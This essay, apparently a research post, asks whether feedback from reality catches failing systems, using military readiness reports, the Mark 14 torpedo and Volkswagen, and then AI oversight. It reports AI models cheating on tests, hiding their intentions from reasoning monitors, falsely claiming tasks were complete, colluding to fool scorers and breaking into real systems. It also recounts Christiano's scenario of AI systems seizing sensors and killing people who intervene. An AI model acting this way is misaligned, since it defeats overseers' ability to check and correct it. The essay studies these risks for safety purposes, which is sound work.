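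Suppose a company has 10,000 shops and usually finds 20 unexplained losses a month. It installs new accounting software, which falsely reports another 30 a month. A shopkeeper who knows 20 others has only about a 6% chance of knowing someone with a false loss in a given month. The courts see one defendant at a time. Only head office can see that the total has risen from 20 to 50, and if it trusts the software, it may conclude that the new system is good at catching thieves.

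Ten times as many shops would produce ten times as many false losses. The pattern would be much clearer at head office, but no easier for an individual shopkeeper to see. Mass use therefore creates more evidence, but the organisation that runs the system may be the only one able to collect it.

Even surveying every developer would not have revealed the error. People's errors tend to cancel out in a large group when they are unrelated, but if nearly everyone overestimates the benefit of AI because it makes work feel easier, a survey of a million people will give a precise but wrong answer. METR found the error with 16 developers because it assigned their tasks at random and compared the times.

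Mass use can expose a fault very quickly if the fault is sudden, easy to show to others and disliked by users, but it does not guarantee exposure. Many AI systems will give users less evidence of faults than ChatGPT did in April 2025. If an AI system wrongly rejects 2% of disability claims, each rejected claimant receives a separate letter with reasons that may look plausible. Claimants cannot see one another's files, and some may believe the letter. Those who appeal will be arguing, as the postmasters did, with an organisation whose records indicate that the system works.

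## What happened when peacetime readiness reports met war?

In peacetime, ministers judge an army by readiness reports, which estimate how much of it could fight if ordered to. The decisive test of these reports is a major war, which is rare, often starts suddenly and is very damaging to lose. Soldiers are the users with the most at stake, and they may learn that a report was false only once the fighting has begun.

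### Why peacetime rewards good reports

An army unit usually reports its readiness by comparing the number of soldiers it has with the number it should have, counting the vehicles and weapons that work, and listing the training its people have completed. Headquarters combines these figures with those from other units, and senior officers often see the result as a slide of green, yellow and red boxes.

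*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) examines how false numbers get into Army reports. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, both retired officers at the US Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to colonels. Many first insisted that they had never filed a false report, but after about 20 minutes they usually started to hint otherwise and then gave examples.

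Part of the problem was that the Army required more training than units had time for. A 2002 study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of compulsory training into 256 available days. Superiors rarely accepted a report of incomplete training. One captain described how a nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another captain had reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, while believing that they would all break down if anyone ordered them to move.

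The people who received such figures often knew they were wrong. "Nobody believes the data," one staff officer at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras. Their disbelief offers some protection, but a general who suspects that a reported 90% is too high still can't tell whether the true figure is 80% or 20%.

Officers who report optimistically are also unlikely to still be in command when war comes. If a commander leads a unit for two years and the unit fights a major war once every 20 years, about one commander in ten will have their reports tested by war. The other nine benefit from a good report and leave any hidden problem to a successor.

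Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample, so their work can't show how common false reports are, and many of their examples concern paperwork that matters little in battle. But the Army had been at war for more than a decade when they wrote, and frequent fighting had not stopped false reporting. Officers described false reports from Iraq and Afghanistan too, and some units left out contacts with the enemy because each contact they reported required a slide presentation.

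### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo. It ran too deep, its magnetic exploder often went off early, and its contact exploder could fail when the torpedo struck a ship squarely. The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for weapons, believed that the torpedo worked, and nobody had falsified a report.

The Bureau had rarely tested it under realistic conditions. Engineers did most of their trials with practice torpedoes to save money, and tests of live ones were "almost nonexistent", according to the Naval Undersea Museum. *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the Bureau's official history of the war, explains how the Navy's tests missed each fault.

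A pressure sensor controlled the torpedo's depth, but engineers had moved the sensor to a position where it could not measure depth properly. The Naval Torpedo Station in Newport, Rhode Island, checked the depth with a recorder that was also badly positioned and made the same error. A torpedo could therefore run ten feet too deep while the recorder showed the right depth. Newport also occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, and the holes indicated a different depth. But the engineers trusted the recorder because nets hang crookedly in a current.

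Fleet exercises could not reveal the error either. Crews set practice torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging the torpedo or the ship, and nobody measured how far under they went. The practice heads were also lighter than the real warheads, which the Bureau kept making heavier.

A clear warning came in 1938, when half the torpedoes that a group of destroyers fired off California malfunctioned. Many came up covered in mud from the seabed, 90 feet down. The Bureau sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling than to the mud.

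The magnetic exploder was a secret device designed to sense a ship's magnetic field and detonate beneath the hull, where the ship had no armour. In May 1926 it sank an old submarine, and the Navy never repeated a destructive test before the war. *A New Perspective* counts two tests in all, both in 1926. The Bureau hid the device from the fleet until 1941, so the crews who would use it could not find its faults. In 1939 a visiting physicist found four causes of early explosions in about a week and warned that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered changes, but they were not enough.

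War exposed the depth error first. Captains reported that well-aimed shots had missed, and in the summer of 1942 the fleet's commander ordered new trials with nets. In those trials, the torpedoes ran an average of ten feet too deep. The Bureau told the fleet about the error on 1 August, almost eight months after Pearl Harbor, and crews began to allow for it when they set the depth.

This repair made the other faults more obvious. Suppose 80 of every 100 well-aimed torpedoes pass under the target, and half of those that hit fail to explode. Captains will see 80 misses and ten duds, and will worry about the misses. Once all 100 torpedoes hit, they will see 50 duds, although the exploder is no worse than before. The real faults interacted in a similar way. The magnetic exploder often didn't go off when the torpedo ran far below a ship, but at the right depth it might go off 50 feet too soon.

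| Fault | Why peacetime tests missed it | Main remedy | Time after Pearl Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | The depth recorder made the same error as the depth control | Crews allowed for the error from August 1942 | 8 months |
| Magnetic exploder went off early | The Navy did no destructive tests after 1926 | Admiral Nimitz ordered his Pacific Fleet crews to switch it off in July 1943 | 19 months |
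| Contact exploder jammed on a hard impact | Newport had strengthened the spring, but later torpedoes were faster and hit harder | A lighter firing pin and a stronger spring, about September 1943 | 21 months |

The Bureau had some reason to blame the crews. Some captains hit with more than 60% of their torpedoes and others with fewer than 10%, using the same equipment in the same waters. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine contact exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. *Torpedoes* concedes that this figure was wrong, but it came from the fleet. Captains often attacked in the dark and could not see the results clearly. Through a periscope, an early explosion could look like a hit, so a fault might be recorded as a success. Submariners thought about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated 2%.

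According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, some captains left port with the magnetic exploder switched on, as ordered, and switched it off once they were out of sight of land. This may have sunk more ships, but if they then reported a hit without mentioning the change, they made the magnetic exploder look better than it was.

On 24 July 1943, the day of Nimitz's order, the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a huge Japanese tanker and then kept firing torpedoes at it. The captain claimed 12 hits from 15 shots, but only the first two salvos exploded. He took one unused torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it. Submariners then fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped unarmed warheads onto steel plates. They found that a direct impact caused so much friction that the firing pin could not set off the warhead, and the Bureau found the same in its own tests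 against armour plate.

The Navy could have done these tests before the war. Admiral Blandy, the head of the Bureau, wrote in 1943 that much of the work "could and should have been accomplished years ago", even with a peacetime budget. He ordered that no new torpedo device become standard until the Navy had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

By January 1944 the torpedo was reliable, and American submarines went on to sink about five million tons of shipping. The United States could spend two years fixing the torpedo because its factories were safe and it had other weapons. The recorder had shared the depth control's error, and AI oversight could fail in the same way. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, both may miss the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the work is correct.

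### Afghanistan's paper soldiers

In Afghanistan, commanders could profit directly from false readiness reports. The United States paid much of the cost of Afghan soldiers and police, and their commanders could pocket the wages of "ghost soldiers", who appeared on the payroll but had deserted, died or never existed.

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American watchdog, had raised concerns about unreliable personnel data since 2011 (SIGAR, 2019). SIGAR's *Afghan National Army* (2015) examined the official figure for September 2014, which put the army at 169,203 people, or 87% of its authorised strength. Inspectors who visited found up to a third of some units missing, Stars and Stripes (2015) reported. On one roster in Herat, a single person appeared to have ticked the spaces where soldiers should have signed. SIGAR warned that year that neither the American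 nor the Afghan government knew how many Afghan troops were actually available, according to Task & Purpose.

The American command tried to solve the problem with a new payroll system that would match soldiers to fingerprints and other biometric records. In 2019 it began to count only people enrolled in this system, and the reported size of the army and police fell from 314,242 to 272,465, according to The Washington Times (2019). The forces were then 79,535 people short of their authorised strength, according to Small Wars Journal's *SIGAR's 44th Quarterly Report to Congress* (2019). Some of the missing 41,777 were probably real soldiers who had not enrolled, rather than ghosts. The Afghan defence ministry rejected the talk of ghost soldiers and cited its biometric checks, TOLOnews reported.

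The lower figure was not reliable either. SIGAR's *DOD'S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022) examined 175,195 records in the new system and found 7,100 duplicate identity numbers. The records listed two soldiers as born in 1900 and another as having joined the army in 2050. SIGAR questioned $232 million in salary payments and concluded that the system's numbers misrepresented what the army could do.

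American assessments of quality were also too generous. One colonel told Wong and Gerras that officers marked partner forces down when an American unit arrived and marked them up again as it prepared to leave. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) reports that the lowest grade for an assessed Afghan unit changed during 2010 from "ineffective" to "established", which left assessors with no grade that sounded like failure.

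Afghan forces faced a partial test in 2015, after international forces had ended their combat mission. The Taliban captured Kunduz, the first provincial capital to fall since the start of the war, and an Afghan army corps collapsed in Helmand. This was clear evidence that Afghan forces could not yet secure the country alone. The United States responded with special forces, marines and air support, and delayed its withdrawal. That was a reasonable way to save Kunduz, but it also hid how weak the Afghan forces were. In 2019 American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes, more than in any year since at least 2009.

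The support disappeared in 2021. The Taliban took 33 of the country's 34 provinces in the ten days from 6 August, capturing some provincial capitals with little or no fighting. By the time they reached Kabul on 15 August, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved.

Ghost soldiers only partly explain the collapse. SIGAR puts the American decision to withdraw first among the immediate causes, because it destroyed morale and took away the air power, maintenance and supplies the Afghans depended on. An accurate headcount would not have shown whether the soldiers would keep fighting without this help. The government fell before it could correct anything, after 20 years and nearly $90 billion of American spending on its forces. The 2022 payroll audit recommended no fixes because the United States was no longer paying Afghan soldiers.

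### Russia in February 2022

The evidence about Russia is less complete because the war continued and the Russian government has not published its pre-war readiness reports. Many Western officials expected Russia to take Kyiv within days of its invasion on 24 February 2022. By early April, Russian troops had left the whole Kyiv region.

Some of the Russian forces' equipment and supply failures are beyond serious doubt. Satellite images showed a column of vehicles about 40 miles long stalled north of Kyiv. Ukrainians photographed many armoured vehicles that Russian crews had abandoned, some with little visible damage. Russian units talked over unencrypted radios, and amateur listeners recorded them.

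At least one official statement soon proved false. In early March President Vladimir Putin said that no conscripts were taking part in the war. On 9 March the defence ministry admitted that some were, and that Ukraine had captured several of them. The Kremlin said that Putin had ordered commanders to leave conscripts out, and that prosecutors would investigate. Subordinates may have misinformed Putin, or he may have known the truth and misled the public.

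The evidence that Russia's stock records were false is weaker. When the army struggled to equip newly mobilised men in the autumn of 2022, Andrei Gurulyov, a general turned member of parliament, publicly asked what had happened to 1.5 million uniforms that should have been in storage. He was well placed to hear about a shortage, but no public audit confirms his number.

Other popular explanations are closer to speculation. Early in the war, photographs of an air-defence vehicle with ruined tyres inspired a theory that neglected maintenance had crippled the army's trucks, but a few photographs can't show how common the problem was. Russian courts have convicted senior defence officials of corruption, including the former deputy minister Timur Ivanov in 2025, but Ivanov's case concerned a bank and the purchase of ferries, so it does not show that stolen maintenance money stopped the advance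 on Kyiv.

A bad plan could also have produced much of what the photographs show. Russia's leaders expected little resistance, and many soldiers learned of the invasion only shortly before it began. Even a well-maintained army might stall if it carried supplies for a short operation and met a determined enemy. The invasion showed that Russia's forces were less capable than its leaders and most foreign observers had thought, but not how much of the error came from false readiness reports.

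Russia was still able to rebuild its forces. It regrouped in eastern Ukraine, mobilised about 300,000 men from September 2022, took old tanks out of storage and kept fighting for years. But it had already lost many of its best troops and its chance of a quick victory.

### Feedback in military AI

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument that people will adopt AI slowly enough to correct it. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, explains in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) why the usual corrections are weaker for military AI.

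Armies fear that an enemy will get ahead of them. Sullivan quotes a Pentagon strategy that describes AI adoption as a race and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It also calls for a review of funding for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. Officers therefore have a reason to put AI in their exercises and, presumably, to report that it helped. An exercise can still expose a bad system, but the people running it have less reason to want that result.

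The people harmed by a mistake are often outsiders. Sullivan says that Israel's use of AI tools raised the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, roughly a 730-fold increase. If the error rate stayed the same, the number of mistakes would have risen just as much. The tools' accuracy is not publicly known. Even if every target was lawful, more targets mean more strikes in which the law may permit some civilian deaths, because commanders weigh the harm of each strike separately. The families of those killed can't cancel the system or sue its maker for a defect.

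Secrecy makes these mistakes harder to trace. A judge can check whether a case cited by a chatbot exists, and a rejected job applicant can sue. After an air strike, investigators may never learn who was in a building, and classified records keep outside researchers from checking the military's account. Sullivan cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012. People made those errors, so AI could reduce them, but outsiders couldn't confirm an improvement without knowing who was hit and seeing the military's records.

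Ukraine offers much faster feedback. Its government-backed technology agency, Brave1, runs a programme called "Test in Ukraine", which lets foreign companies try their weapons in combat conditions. The companies get performance data in real time, and Brave1's head says they receive expert comments almost instantly instead of waiting months for testing permits. Sullivan objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences when an untested weapon fails.

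The programme shows that feedback from war can be fast. If a drone loses its signal and crashes, its operator knows at once, and the maker can change the design before the next flight. This is a far better test than a laboratory without an enemy. But the feedback mainly concerns faults that the operator can see and wants to fix. If a drone reaches its target and explodes, the maker may record a success even if the people there were civilians. A month of successful flights is also weak evidence of how thousands of such drones would behave under another country's command, against an enemy who had studied them.

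### Why there might be no war to expose the failure

A major war would probably reveal whether people had lost control of their automated armies. In 2021 Christiano imagined a slow catastrophe in which AI systems run much of the economy and the armed forces and eventually corrupt the sensors that people rely on. A reader asked why the armies in this scenario fight only simulated wars.

The reader pointed out that wars have been common in history. Rapid technological change could make them more likely, because a country that gains an advantage, or thinks it has, may decide to use it. Nuclear weapons may have prevented a major war for about 70 years, though that could also have been luck. They might stop preventing one if one side learned to shoot down missiles or prevent their launch.

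Christiano replied that the absence of war mostly reflected the recent trend. He said a war might break out before AI began to transform the world very quickly, and the period of rapid change would then be much shorter than 70 years. He accepted that the peace might be partly due to luck.

His reply depends heavily on how long the fast period lasts. He centred the scenario on about three years but thought anything from three to 30 was plausible. If the chance of a major war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one is 3% over three years and 26% over 30. If rapid change raises the annual chance to 4%, these figures rise to about 12% and 71%. People would therefore be unwise to count on a war to reveal the problem during a three-year transformation. Over 30 years a war might well happen, though it could come too early to test the most capable systems.

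Even a well-timed war might not leave enough time to fix a hidden fault. The US Navy spent 25 months of the war making the Mark 14 torpedo reliable. In Christiano's scenario, defence officials expect a war between automated forces to unfold extremely quickly, so the army with the fault might lose before anyone diagnosed it.

### What exercises and small wars can reveal

Sceptics can reply that exercises and smaller conflicts test parts of an army before a major war does, and with much less loss. The American and Afghan cases support them. The Navy had a warning from muddy torpedoes in 1938, and Kunduz fell six years before Kabul. In both cases somebody had good evidence of the weakness while there was still time to act.

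But the warnings did not lead to adequate repairs. The Bureau's investigator blamed the destroyer crews, and American air power rescued the Afghan forces without making them able to fight alone. People who trust an indicator can usually blame a single bad result on special circumstances, and sometimes they are right, since crews do mishandle torpedoes.

A partial test can also give false confidence. Russia said that about 200,000 people took part in its Zapad exercise in September 2021, five months before the invasion. By 2018 it had also sent more than 63,000 military personnel to Syria, according to its defence ministry. They gained combat experience there, but Russia fought mainly from the air, against opponents with little air defence. It did not have to supply a large invasion by road against another state's army, as it later failed to do near Kyiv.

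The trials of 1942 and 1943 worked much better. Submarine commanders wanted accurate results because their own crews were in danger. They fired the torpedoes they actually used and looked for holes in nets and dents in warheads, evidence that did not depend on Newport's recorder. Armies could test AI similarly by letting an independent team choose the conditions and protecting officers who report a failure.

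AI systems are easier to test than torpedoes, because a military can run a simulated battle thousands of times without destroying anything. But if designers train and test a system in the same simulator, any mistake in the simulator will affect both the training and the test. For example, if they forgot to include radio jamming by an enemy, the test won't reveal the omission, however many times they run it.

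In Christiano's scenario, exercises do catch a serious fault. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city if it also corrupts communications so that everything still looks fine. People discover this and add satellites and other sensors. The fix works as long as at least one of those sources can still show who holds the city.

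## Can a system that anticipates the checks pass them and still diverge?

Extra sensors can stop a system from repeating a trick already caught. They help less against a strategic optimiser, which plans for the checks it will face and treats each new sensor as one more thing that has to look right. This is the proponents' strongest reply to the sceptics. They accept that reality feedback may work well for years, but argue that each correction also trains the systems that will eventually escape it.

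### Christiano's 2021 story

Paul Christiano gave this reply in 2021 in an informal story. In it, AI systems run factories and warehouses, manage investments, and design weapons and other AI systems. People cannot understand the designs well enough to judge them, so they judge the results. They know that shareholders get paid and customers like the products.

The first systems exploit this crudely. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out when trying to withdraw it. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports excellent quarterly results that don't reflect any revenue. Sceptics predict failures like these, and people catch them much as sceptics expect.

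People then change the training. If a fund turns out to be a fraud, even much later, the system that chose it receives a large penalty. If someone corrects an audit, the corrected figure replaces the old one. The systems learn that a good early report is only evidence of how a choice will finally be judged, which also depends on whether anything looks suspicious the next year. They stop choosing investments that people will later recognise as frauds.

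People also strengthen the measurements. They audit the auditors and put cameras in the auditors' offices. Anyone who tampers with one camera's link still has a hundred others to deal with. When criminals start using untraceable drones, new surveillance and liability rules make someone pay for the damage, and the attacks stay rare.

Meanwhile, AI systems take over designing and installing the sensors and enforcing the liability rules. The rules seem to work, because nobody is getting hurt, but people no longer know how they work.

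At first, AI watchdogs can explain why a small anomaly is part of a larger danger, and people act on the warning. Later, people can't tell sound warnings from bogus ones. An auditor trained to be suspicious always reports a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand, while other auditors report no problem. Inspectors who take a factory apart find machinery whose purpose they can't work out, and they have to ask another AI system whether the factory makes widgets or weapons.

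By now every system has learned to prevent reports of trouble. The dependable way to do that was to prevent the trouble itself while people understood the sensors, but once machines have built the sensors, seizing them works too. At the end of the story, the systems take over the data centres, replace the incoming data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and none of this appears in any report.

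Christiano assumes that training succeeds in an important sense, because the systems in this story keep trying to make things look good to well-informed human judges and don't plot against people from the start. The prosperity is real, with new homes and better health, so people have little reason for alarm in their ordinary lives.

The crucial step is that people lose the ability to judge the sensors. AI can improve any measurement that people already know how to score, but somebody has to recognise which new measurement would reveal more. In the story, people do this slowly, and by the end far too slowly to keep up with the machines.

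### What a late penalty teaches

In 2022 Christiano described the same process on a smaller scale, using the example of a business whose code-writing system has learned to hide faults briefly. The business later discovers the tampering, perhaps because customers did not return. It labels those incidents as bad behaviour and trains the system to avoid them.

Known tampering then stops, either because the system has become honest or because it now tampers only in ways the business won't discover within the period it reviews.

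Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the general rule. The business wanted a system that did nothing bad, but trained it on whether anyone eventually *noticed* something bad.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a system. Of these, 900 tamper in ways that come to light within a year, 50 in ways that take longer, and 50 are honest. After a year the developer discards every version it has caught. Known tampering falls from 90% to zero, but half of the 100 remaining versions still tamper. A five-year review might catch another 40, leaving ten tamperers among 60 versions, or about 17%. The tampering of those ten stays hidden for more than five years. If honest versions had been common at the start, the developer would have ended up with far fewer tamperers.

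Christiano worries that if people keep extending the review, they will remove every failure they can find and correct, leaving only those they can't correct because they have lost control. They may also turn a system that pursued results within the next hour into one that plans for years. One reader asked how a system trained only on short tasks could plan that far ahead. Christiano replied that language models are trained to predict the next word, yet learn a reasonable amount about how events unfold over long periods.

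A 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI produced the worse of the two outcomes on a small scale. They penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and kept cheating. This supports part of Christiano's argument, though the penalty was for the model's reasoning, not for tampering discovered late.

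### Judging results or judging steps

The business in Christiano's example uses outcome-based feedback. It runs the code, measures how the servers perform and reads what users say. With process-based feedback, it would read the code before running it, ask the system to explain its decisions, and score the work on the code and explanations alone. A system gains nothing by falsifying a server log if the log does not affect its score.

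In the city with 500 water pumps, outcome-based feedback would reward the maintenance system for the reported share of working pumps. Process-based feedback would reward it when engineers approved its testing schedule. The engineers would then see the rule that counts unavailable pumps as sound, although they would still have to recognize what was wrong with it.

The drawback of process-based feedback is that people can approve only what they understand. Christiano thinks running an engineer's code is an extremely useful way to judge it, and becomes more important when the engineer is better than the judges. A company that relies on process-based feedback might therefore get less from the same AI than a rival that trains on results. He doesn't know how large this disadvantage would be.

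A reviewer's approval is an indicator too, and AI systems can learn to win it without doing better work. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described one researcher's experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks. The models often stopped early, skipped the harder parts and claimed to have finished. The write-up sometimes convinced a second copy of the model, assigned to review the work, that the task was complete. This occasionally happened even when the researcher had told the reviewing copy to look for that exact type of cheating. Runs in which the model cheated tended to accomplish less but look better than other runs.

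These are one person's impressions from unusually hard tasks. The same essay notes that, if asked directly, the models typically admit at once that they didn't complete the instructions. It attributes the behavior to poor training incentives and reports no sign of a coherent hidden plan.

Anthropic caught a similar problem during training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company undid three days of work on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. This supports the sceptics, since the company noticed the change and could return to an earlier version.

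### Volkswagen's two sets of results

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known human precedent for passing a check by recognising it. The company installed software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxide in normal driving, according to *Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

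The software was in cars from model years 2009 to 2015. About 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008 may have had it, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. Official checks on cars already in use did not reveal the problem.

Researchers discovered the fraud through a study meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, chose American models as its example and hired researchers at West Virginia University, who tested three cars on the road and in the laboratory between March and May 2013. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

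Correcting the problem took much longer than measuring it. The team submitted its report in May 2014, Volkswagen began a voluntary recall that December, and its engineers admitted to the software on 3 September 2015, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019). Between the recall and the admission, California's regulator tested the repair and found that emissions were still too high. The EPA issued its formal notice on 18 September, 28 months after the road tests ended and about seven years after the first sales.

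A small university team exposed Volkswagen's emissions deception with three cars and a few months of testing. The team succeeded because Volkswagen had written its software for the official test, which ordinary driving did not resemble. A system that learned from being caught would be harder to expose. If a manufacturer also trained its software on the results of road tests, the software might learn to keep emissions low everywhere, or only where instruments could measure them.

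### How often current models cheat

AI systems already take shortcuts that their testers have forbidden. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives models cybersecurity puzzles with rules about what they may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model examined sometimes tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

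The models' own accounts were poor evidence. When AISI asked them about their attempts to cheat, they did not reliably report them, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out. AISI reviews its published results by hand and knows of no model that cheated without being caught, but it would not know about cheating that its reviewers missed.

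Cheating can make a test score badly misleading. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but honestly solved only 26.1%. Warnings cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but they made four of the models cheat more, and the cheating that remained took a different form. This resembles the pattern Christiano describes, in which incidents become fewer and those left are of a different kind, although the study changed the models' instructions and not their training.

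Some newer models cheat much less. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Faisal reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates of 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

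Such a wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, so developers can't simply train on them. But Gray Swan can count only the cheating it recognises, so a rate of 0.8% has the same two possible explanations as the clean record in Christiano's example.

Low rates are especially hard to interpret when a model can tell that it is in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests after training against such actions. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

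### Anthropic's incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task.

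In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed that evidence to other copies of Mythos 5 one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

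Here the model treated the real world as a test and behaved worse, whereas people usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic suspects that models are prone to mistaking the real world for a test because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

The biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems. When Anthropic ran the system over the record, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In another of the incidents, however, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. Process-based feedback faces the same difficulty, since a model's explanation can reveal a problem or make it seem acceptable.

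Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted misbehaviour this severe. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and did not include the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. Staff found that incident in August while gathering records for an outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This feedback from reality was thorough, but it depended on the models having left the records intact.

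The finding of no concealment has limits. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note, an effect Anthropic considers small. The assessment also leaves out a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. That August, Stokel-Walker reported on AISI's findings in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

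An audit can miss misalignment. Anthropic deliberately made a misaligned model by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model seemed normal in ordinary conversation, and its overall score on the company's automated audit improved slightly. But in a simulated task that it could not complete honestly, it attacked an outside company in 38% of runs. None of the production models that Anthropic tested did so.

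### Would the concealment hold?

Sceptics reply that tampering leaks into so many records that no system could hide all of it. The strength of this reply depends on whether the records are independent. Suppose 100 sensors each have a 10% chance of revealing an incident. If they work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.003%. If they all send their data to one computer and the system controls that computer, 100 sensors are no better than one. In Christiano's story, people start with independent sensors and gradually end up with something like the single computer. Concealment can also fail many times along the way, as long as it succeeds at the end.

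ARC explains well why tampering without a trace would be hard. It is almost absurd to imagine a human rebellion succeeding in the modern world without leaving a trace. People could refuse any plan whose records *might* be the product of tampering, without having to prove that a rebellion was under way, and they could watch for systems that delegate the tampering to others. ARC still doubts that this is enough, because a successful rebellion could rewrite the records afterwards, and because a world in which only superior force stops the most capable systems from tampering seems unstable.

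A check that is almost always right can also fail once something searches for ways to pass it. ARC's example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number *n* passes the test for another number *a* if *a* to the power *n* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes for every *a*. Between 2 and 10,000, 1,236 numbers pass for every *a*, and 1,229 of them are prime, so a randomly chosen number that passes is 99.4% likely to be prime. But someone who searches that range for a number above 2 that passes and is also one more than a perfect cube will find only 1,729, which is not prime because it equals 7 × 13 × 19.

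The extra requirement excluded all the real primes and left a number that passed the test without being prime. Similarly, if an AI searches for a plan that satisfies every sensor and meets a very demanding target, there may be no plan that does both without tampering. Mathematicians did not find practical tests that catch these false primes until the 1970s. ARC hopes to tell real success from tampering by examining how a model arrives at its predictions. It estimated a chance of about 20% that a sufficiently general version of this idea is true.

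A reader of the 2021 story asked why a security system would not earn a large reward by revealing what the other AI systems were planning. Christiano answered that if people could understand the evidence, they would already have trained some systems to explain it to them. The story works only if the plan would not look clearly bad to people even after someone had pointed out every catch. The systems need not be allies, because many of them could do better if people were deceived, even though they compete all the time. Christiano called the incomprehensible plan one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view.

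AI systems already catch each other's misconduct. AISI and Anthropic have used language models to search for it in records that people could never have read in full. AI systems can also cooperate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had worked out how to communicate, and that agents worked together to try to fool an automated scorer. These agents came from one developer and faced the same test, so they are weak evidence about how competitors would behave.

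Cheating may spread among agents even when a reviewer rejects it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Letting agents see one another's rejected work may therefore teach them how to cheat.

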